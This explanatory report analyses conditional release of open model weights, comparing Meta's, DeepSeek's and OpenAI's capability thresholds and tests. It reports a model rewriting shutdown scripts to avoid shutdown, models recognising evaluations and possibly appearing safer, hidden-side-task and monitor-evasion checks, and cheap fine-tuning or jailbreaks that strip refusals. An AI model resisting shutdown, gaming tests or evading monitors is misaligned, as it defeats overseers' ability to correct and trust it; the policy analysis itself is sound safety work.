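# Conditional openness: releasing AI model weights below dangerous-capability thresholds

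## What conditional openness claims and why weights are treated differently

Conditional openness is the position that a developer should publish an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, if the model stays below a defined threshold of dangerous capability, and withhold them if it crosses that threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is the main example. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has long published its models' weights, posted a similar rule on 3 December 2026. The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 found that the document was gone from the company's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

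Training a large model is expensive and produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training process, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. The usual alternative is hosted access, where users reach the model through the developer's website or programming interface, and the developer can monitor them, filter inputs and outputs, and cut off access.

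### What a developer gives up by publishing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but faulty copies would have stayed in use wherever their owners preferred them or hadn't heard of the fix. Because release is irreversible, a developer that waits keeps the option to publish later.

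Developers also lose the ability to enforce filters and monitor use once they release the weights. Developers of hosted models rely on safeguards outside the model: classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts. A developer can ship a filter with published weights, but Casper and colleagues note that a user who runs the model can easily switch it off. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

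That leaves the safeguards inside the model, chiefly its trained refusals, and fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it takes a tiny fraction of the original effort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another had a comparable effect with roughly a hundred examples. Even harmless training data can accidentally weaken refusals. Closed models are also vulnerable to a degree, since researchers have removed the protections from one through its developer's fine-tuning service. But a developer can shut down or police such a service, and the attack is far cheaper when the weights are public.

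Most users' lack of skill offers limited protection, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models need substantial computing power to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk from frontier models among well-resourced actors. Because copies also cross borders freely, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

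Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because fine-tuning then has less dangerous knowledge to bring out. Several experiments have reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons topics this way. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A version of filtering tried on gpt-oss did not work. No one knows whether filtering can remove hacking ability while preserving the defensive skills that rely on the same knowledge. A user can also supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

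Because developers cannot take back published weights, they have to estimate before release what a capable adversary could get out of the model with every filter gone and the refusals trained away. The decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and few safeguards can be relied on once weights are published. Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold should be lower for an open-weight release than for a hosted one, because an ability that is tolerable behind a monitored interface can be intolerable in a model that people can download.

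### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the case for conditional openness runs as follows.

1. Open weights bring large benefits to research, competition, privacy and the outside inspection of models.
2. Most models, when published, add little to the risk that existing models and tools already create.
3. Some future models could add catastrophic risk.
4. Tests before release can tell these two groups of models apart well enough to act on.

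It follows that a developer should publish by default and withhold the models that the tests place above the threshold.

Even authors who want tighter limits acknowledge that open weights have benefits. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. An organisation with sensitive records can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending any data to a supplier. Small firms can build on a capable model without paying to train it, which weakens the dominance of the few companies that can afford to train one. The economic value of these benefits is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they used evidence on open-source software instead, which is expected to contribute about 2.2% of national GDP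 in the long run, according to one econometric study. Open-source software is only a rough guide, though, because anyone can read and rebuild it, which they can't do with weights alone.

The claim that most models add little risk refers to marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a model gives instructions that anyone could find with a search engine in a minute, publishing it adds almost no risk, however alarming the instructions look. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned earlier work on this idea into a procedure, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them,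 gives evidence of the risk that the published weights would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

The 2024 paper applied this standard to earlier studies of misuse and found them insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society. In its two worked cases, it found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools, but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent, where good defences were hard to find. A report the same year from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor and act as capabilities grew.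 Both judgements concern models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they support the premise as it stood in 2024 but are little evidence about the newest releases.

Another weakness of marginal risk is that its baseline moves. A developer compares a new model with a reference model that is already available, and each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), note that increases that look acceptable one at a time can compound into a large one. For example, ten releases that each raise a risk by 10% leave it about 2.6 times as high as before. A developer can guard against this by setting a red line, a level of risk that it will not accept whatever other models can do. Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether to release a model, because the procedure has no way to weigh the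 added risk against the benefits, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges.

The premise about catastrophe is only that such models could emerge in the future. Writers usually make it concrete with a threat scenario, which describes how a person or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. For example, a person with modest training might make a pathogen with a model's help, or an automated attack might target power grids. Casper and colleagues argue that open models could soon cross critical risk thresholds, because developers of closed models have reported that their systems are approaching them and estimates put open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind. Özcan and colleagues concede that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because no release can be reversed. The case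 is strongest for misuse, and Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control over AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

Conditional openness therefore depends on tests of uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with the tools that person already has. Questioning the finished model gives only a lower bound, because a refusal hides what the model could do. To find the upper bound, a tester has to fine-tune the model for harm before measuring it, as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues recommend this, but they report that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall a published one, even rough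 tests can be good enough to act on if the threshold leaves a wide margin, though this means holding back some harmless models.

Critics who favor unrestricted openness mostly reject the argument's premise about catastrophe, or deny that anyone has shown a release would add that much risk. Critics who advocate safety mostly reject the premise about tests, and some also doubt that the added risk stays small as releases accumulate.

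### Between open and closed

Conditional openness is a position between the view that developers should publish weights whatever the model can do and the view that they should keep all frontier models closed. Under it, developers publish the weights of most models and withhold those of the most dangerous, based on measurements of what each model can do. Companies do not always fit one position. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Yet OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, and Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of its newest model. A company may also withhold weights to protect its business rather than because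 the model is dangerous.

The view grew out of two commitments that Meta held at once. It had long argued for open source, and in May 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, still called wide access essential to innovation. His statement appeared in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for a voluntary agreement that Meta and 15 other companies had just joined at a summit in Seoul. Under that agreement, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at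 all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. By March 2025 twelve companies, including Meta, had published policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them.

The Seoul text applies to any deployment and has no specific rule about when to publish weights. A company that only hosts its models can often comply by adding filters and checks as capabilities rise. A company that publishes weights loses those measures on release, so its commitment is largely a promise to withhold some weights.

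### Release in tiers

A developer can withhold a model's weights from the public and still give some outsiders access to the model. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes several tiers of access. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would allow downloads only to researchers whose credentials it had verified, much as UK Biobank vets those who request its medical data. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they run experiments without holding the weights. The developer would release nothing if no form of release were safe.

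The proposal is stricter than conditional openness in one respect. Under a rule like Meta's, publication is the default unless a test gives a reason against it, whereas Özcan and colleagues would open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. If a model's test results were unclear, Meta's kind of rule would allow its release and the proposal would not. Letting vetted researchers download the weights also carries a risk, because their copies could leak and a leak is as irreversible as publication. Özcan and colleagues therefore want recipients to meet security standards. They leave the thresholds to be worked out, mainly by government AI safety institutes.

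Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme with three zones: full release where the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, staged or restricted access where the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and suspension where a model crosses a red line. They cite one example of the middle zone, GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework. Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

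The EU's AI Act draws a comparable line. *Article 53* exempts developers from two documentation duties if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model carries systemic risk. *Article 51* presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Neither article forbids developers to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk.

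## Meta's thresholds and the models it has released or withheld

Meta's rules start from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and work back to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. Meta (2025) chose this order for the first version of its Frontier AI Framework because capabilities change quickly, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. A capability alone is also a poor guide to danger, since the same knowledge of biology can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. In April 2026, Meta replaced the first version with a second, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps nearly the same steps but changes the tests and their consequences.

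### From a catastrophic outcome to a release decision

Meta builds thresholds around an outcome only if it meets four criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path. It must be catastrophic, with devastating and potentially irreversible effects on a large scale. It must be "net new", meaning that it could not be brought about with existing tools at the same scale, for the same cost or by the same kind of attacker. And the harm must be immediate, or impossible to prevent once the outcome has occurred.

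The net new criterion makes marginal risk part of the framework from the start. Expert criminals already break into company networks and hold them to ransom, so that outcome alone does not count as net new. It could count if a model let a novice carry out the same attack or cut its cost to a fraction. Harms that build up gradually fail the last criterion, and Meta leaves them to its other safety processes.

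For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios and lists the enabling capabilities a model would need. One cyber outcome in the first version was the fully automated compromise of a large company network protected by best security practice, with every machine patched and multi-factor login in place. In the matching scenario, an automated system breaks in, finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine and copies the data out, either very quickly or for far less than criminals charge for such work. The enabling capability was reliable, professional-level performance on complex "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a system to find hidden text.

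One biological outcome in version 2 is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In the scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work. To help them do this, a model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts.

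Testing comes in stages. Meta first checks whether the model has all the enabling capabilities and is good enough at them. If so, it tests whether the model could make the scenario itself possible. The evidence can include red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful help out of the model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. In the first version, the results placed a model at one of three levels:

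- Moderate: the model would not provide "significant uplift" towards any threat scenario. Meta could release it.
- High: the model provides significant uplift, meaning that it greatly improves performance on a key task, but it does not make any full scenario possible. Meta would not release it, would limit access to a core research team, and would add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate.
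- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned form of release. Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

A leadership team then reviewed the residual risk and either approved the release, asked for more tests or required more safeguards. Meta would withhold any model at the high risk level or above, so the decision to release weights depended on "significant uplift", which Meta did not quantify. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to set a numerical threshold, so senior managers would make the final decision with expert advice.

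A model that could carry out a listed scenario would not necessarily be placed at the critical level. Meta would first pause and look for other barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and assess the model again. This is reasonable where the original scenario was only one part of a long path to disaster, but it also let Meta revise the test after seeing the model's results, without outside approval.

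### What changed in April 2026

Version 2 changed the main test, so a model now reaches the high level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. To "uniquely enable" a scenario, a model has to be the essential controlling factor, which is much harder to show. Meta's change log presents this as a lower bar for both the high and critical levels. The change matters less for decisions about publishing weights, since the first version already rated a model high for significant uplift. It matters more at the critical level, which a model can now reach during development if continuing to build it could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta's examples for chemical and biological weapons include theft of the weights and misuse inside the company.

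The second version softened the wording of the consequences. "Stop development" became "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations". The conditions changed less. Under the first version, Meta could resume development once it had found adequate safeguards. Under the second, it may continue with a critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The default therefore changed from halting development to allowing it to continue under conditions.

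No level in version 2 by itself requires Meta to withhold weights. The restriction comes from Meta's safeguard tests, which consider different attackers depending on the form of release. For a hosted model, Meta considers people who use it through a programming interface and try to trick it past its refusals. For an open-weight model, it also considers people who can retrain it. A safeguard might therefore pass the first test and fail the second, in which case Meta could host the model but not publish its weights. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also commits to training the model further in the dangerous field as part of its capability tests, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.

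Meta's stated commitment to openness also weakened. In the first version of its framework, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, in line with the framework. The corresponding passage in version 2 still lists transparency as a benefit of sharing weights but omits that statement.

A small addition to the net new criterion may matter more than any of this. An outcome now counts as new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, existing tools arguably included AI models already on the market, so a danger could drop out of the framework once any company had released a model that created it. The new wording keeps such dangers in scope, which removes one form of the moving baseline. Another form remains, because Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet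 and existing AI models. As those models improve, the control group does better and the measured uplift of each new model shrinks, even if the total danger is growing.

### Which weaknesses of the first version remain

The first version's cyber threshold was very high because its scenario required a fully patched target with state-of-the-art protection. A model that could break into organisations with ordinary defences, such as many hospitals and small firms, could have stayed below it. Version 2 largely fixes this by requiring only that the target have the security typical of its kind.

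The cyber tests are also more definite. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. Meta's examples of results that would confirm the rating are a complete attack on a realistic corporate network that sets off no alerts, and working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. An outsider could in principle check results like these, but could not check "significant uplift".

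The first version was also vague about safeguards. Its threshold table required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate without defining what success would look like. Version 2 gives an illustrative standard for biological risk, based on a set of dangerous requests called BioTIER. The model, or the system around it, has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. This standard is lenient, since a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests under attack and still meet it. It also measures refusals, which tells us little about open weights. Meta says it will consider attackers who retrain a model but gives no figure for how well a safeguard must hold up against them.

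The first version covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are mainly problems of misuse. Version 2 adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta finds the eventual harms hard to foresee, so it focuses on two failures that would precede them, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. One early check is whether a model can carry out a hidden side task while still doing its main task well. If it can, Meta then tests whether it can also evade a monitor.

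This answers the objection about scope but has little effect on openness. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely under any form of deployment, including internal use, so the new domain gives it no particular reason to withhold weights.

Meta may have changed its rules again since April. When it published its largest open Muse model in October, it said it had applied the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), does not list that framework's thresholds. Version 2 is therefore a guide to what Meta's tests should involve, but not proof of the exact rule it used in October.

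### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, was an early test of the revised rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the model was likely high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with them. It rated the model moderate risk or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta then released Muse Spark as the model behind its Meta AI assistant but did not publish the weights.

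The high rating would have made open release difficult, because the safeguards that lowered the risk would have had to survive retraining by anyone who downloaded the weights. This is an inference from the framework. Meta's finding about residual risk explains why it was willing to host the model, but not why it withheld the weights.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had previously tested. A model that can recognise a test may refuse more often during the test than in ordinary use, so the refusal results may make Muse Spark look safer than it is, even as a hosted model.

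Later Muse Spark reports do not suggest that the underlying danger had gone away. In June, Meta added Muse Spark Contemplating to Meta AI. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), the company could not rule out a high rating for chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but judged the residual risk moderate or lower in all three domains. Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, was also available to outside developers through a programming interface. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the high threshold depends on what a model can do. Better safeguards can lower the residual risk but do not change the initial rating.

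Meta published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August. It has about 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Meta produced it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Compressed versions run on a single consumer graphics card. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer fell outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, as a precaution, and rated it moderate or lower in all three domains.

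Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. On six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, Meta found that Glimmer performed about as well as two open-weight models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. It scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six, including VCT, where Glimmer scored 37.0% and Kimi K3 48.0%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to create new threats. Further tests, on the obstacles that would stop a real attacker, led to the same rating.

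The comparison with Kimi K3 is a marginal-risk argument that Glimmer added little danger because people could already download a more capable model. The argument is persuasive for a model this small, but it uses existing AI as the baseline, which Meta's revised "net new" criterion no longer does. It also would not show whether Kimi K3 was itself too dangerous to publish.

Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ratings. This comparison has a gap because attackers could use the two models in very different ways. Muse Spark was hosted, and the framework does not require a cyber test after fine-tuning for hosted models without a fine-tuning service. Anyone could fine-tune Glimmer, but its card reports no test after fine-tuning in any domain. Meta was not breaking its own rules, since it had classed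 Glimmer as outside them, and the difference in size makes unexpected dangerous capabilities less likely.

### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published on 15 October, was the harder case. It was a full-sized model with 816 billion parameters that could run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had been unable to rule out that earlier models in the series posed high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. The release came with software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more useful to honest developers and easier for others to alter.

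Meta presented the release as a way to spread the benefits of advanced AI and to help safety research across the field. It acknowledged that open weights raise considerations of their own and said it had therefore given the model additional safety training. Meta reported that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement contains no domain ratings or results from tests run after fine-tuning. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

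That leaves open how a model from this series qualified, and the possible explanations have very different implications for safety. Meta may have fine-tuned it for chemistry and biology and found that it still fell short of the high threshold, which would mean the earlier ratings were cautious. Or the model may have been high risk, and Meta judged that the new safeguards would withstand retraining. That would be a strong claim given how cheaply researchers have removed refusals from other models. The October framework may also set a different threshold from April's.

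Under version 2, Meta promised to update a model's safety report promptly when it moved the model from closed to open release. The rule allows the update to come soon after the release, when outsiders who find a mistake in the report can no longer affect the decision to release the weights.

Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days before it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but it kept Muse Wonder's weights closed. Muse Wonder is available through Meta's API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta told Bloomberg that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

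Wang's reason is a general policy about Meta's best models and does not depend on Wonder having crossed a threshold. Under a capability threshold, Meta would publish its strongest model if tests showed it to be safe enough, and would keep withholding a dangerous one even after better models appeared. Under a policy of holding back the most advanced technology, a model can become eligible for release simply because Meta has built a better one. The October releases fit the second policy at least as well as the first, because Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder by the time it opened Muse Spark 1.2.

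## How other developers set and test their thresholds

A model crosses one of Meta's thresholds if it could help bring about a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance. A developer can instead set a threshold by asking whether a new model is more capable in a dangerous field than the models people can already use. This is much easier to test, because the developer can run the same benchmarks on all of them and compare the scores. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure how much closer a model would bring a terrorist to a working weapon. But even if a comparison shows that a new model is weaker than one already available, both could still be dangerous.

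Most developers use both comparisons with other models and limits on harm. Meta, for example, compared Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3. DeepSeek relies more heavily on comparison but adds limits on harm for its more capable models.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy summary is no longer on its website, and it is unclear whether the company still intends to follow the policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, defined as using persuasion or deception to influence many people or important decision-makers. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, regardless of its overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that trails the leaders in general ability could still be the best available at finding software flaws.

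In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of frontier reference models, which are the leading models that companies offer only through hosted access. As Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains, the result places the model at one of three levels:

- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights after the usual safety assessment.
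- L2: the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier reference models. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, put safeguards in place and get the approval of its AI ethics committee. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
- L3: the model matches or exceeds the frontier reference models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin between the residual risk and the red line, and the company has documented that margin internally. The committee must approve these releases too.

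The comparison therefore decides how much scrutiny a model gets, while at L2 and L3 the red lines limit the harm that DeepSeek will accept. DeepSeek drew them from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports five kinds of red line, defined by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. This is close to Meta's method of writing threat scenarios, so the two companies differ less over their most capable models than their level names suggest.

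They differ more at L1. Suppose the strongest open-weight model already gives dangerous help with pathogens. A slightly weaker new model would be L1 in that area, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis. Each stronger open release also raises the point at which L2 begins. As a partial check, DeepSeek's policy summary requires the company to record both a release's marginal risk and how much it adds to cumulative risk. But the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

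Most of the people who make that judgement are insiders. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek requires its model evaluation teams to be independent of its release management teams. If the company finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

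Anyone with the benchmarks could test whether DeepSeek had assigned a published model to the right level. The safety margin, which matters most for the most capable models, is harder to check because DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis behind it.

### Testing a model without its hosted safeguards

DeepSeek assesses open weights and hosted access separately, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company must test every open-weight candidate without them (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

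The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, such as whether it can deceive people and whether it does so unprompted. The lack of a harmful tendency is more reassuring in a hosted model than in one with open weights, because someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to behave differently.

In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. It also compared the model with the April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In the loss-of-control tests, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them.

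These two figures may not reflect real use, because Concordia found that V4 Pro often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test. To escape control, the model would also need skills beyond resisting shutdown, and it showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

The results on misuse are more relevant to open release. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and adapted them as they went, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

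V4 Pro also shows that comparing models can overlook potentially harmful capabilities. Concordia judged V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested, which suggests that the model would be L1 throughout under DeepSeek's new policy. Yet V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help people troubleshoot laboratory work. It can also help users find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. A harm-based rule would require the developer to decide whether this help was enough to matter, whereas DeepSeek's rule exempts V4 Pro from the closer analysis because a stronger open-weight model exists.

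DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but the two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or block the findings. Concordia is also less independent because it co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek has adopted. The evaluation appeared more than three months after the version it covers, too late to influence the release decision.

A bigger limitation is that Concordia tested V4 Pro only through a programming interface, which shows what people can get out of the model with prompts but not what they could get by retraining it. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Concordia wrote with Z.AI, say developers need to test the effects of retraining before they release weights. DeepSeek's own test without hosted safeguards has the same gap if the company only switches off the filters, because the model's trained refusals stay in place. Those refusals may not hold. Stan (2026),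 in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that an earlier test by the US research group FAR.AI found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had carried out the harder test more than a year earlier, on its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could do with it. They tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the retrained versions with other open-weight models and with closed ones.

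Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" capability level of its safety framework in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI wrote that these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

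The comparison with o3 connects the two kinds of threshold, because if o3 is below the High level and the retrained gpt-oss is weaker than o3, gpt-oss should be below the High level too. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with other open-weight models alone, because OpenAI had already judged o3 against a fixed standard. The conclusion depends on OpenAI's rating of o3 being correct, though, and the gap between the two models was very small on at least one test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

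DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored about as well as gpt-oss, which partly explains why OpenAI thought the added risk was small. Under DeepSeek's current scheme, gpt-oss would probably have been rated L2 in biology, since it matched or slightly exceeded the best open-weight models. It would have needed a red-line analysis before release.

A test like this also depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. OpenAI's researchers had expertise that few criminals could match, but they had to finish before the release, while an attacker can work on published weights for years and use techniques invented after the test. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or state them inconsistently. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available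 time. This would resemble the way medical researchers register their plans before a trial, and it would make clear which attackers a safety finding covers.

In July 2026, after Kimi K3's release showed how close a Chinese open-weight model could come to the American frontier, OpenAI signed a public letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the other signatories. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), cites the success of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Signing it did not commit OpenAI or Google to releasing any particular model, or to a test that a model must pass before release.

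### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights than for hosted access because an attacker could retrain an open-weight model to be more dangerous and run it without filters or monitoring. Suppose a company treats a hosted model as dangerous once it scores 70 on a test of harmful biology. An open-weight model might score 60 as released and reach 70 after retraining, so the developer should treat it as dangerous at 60. These numbers are invented, and the framework leaves how much lower to set the open-weight threshold to the developer's overall judgement.

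The allowance is needed partly because of retraining and partly because publishing the weights makes a model available to everyone, from ordinary users to teams with the skill and money of an AI company, and the developer cannot exclude anyone. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so an allowance that was generous for a small model could be too small for a frontier one.

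A developer that measures the retrained model, as OpenAI did, needs a smaller allowance, because the score already includes some of the capability an attacker could add. There is still a case for a lower threshold, since the testers may have missed something and the developer can't respond after releasing the weights.

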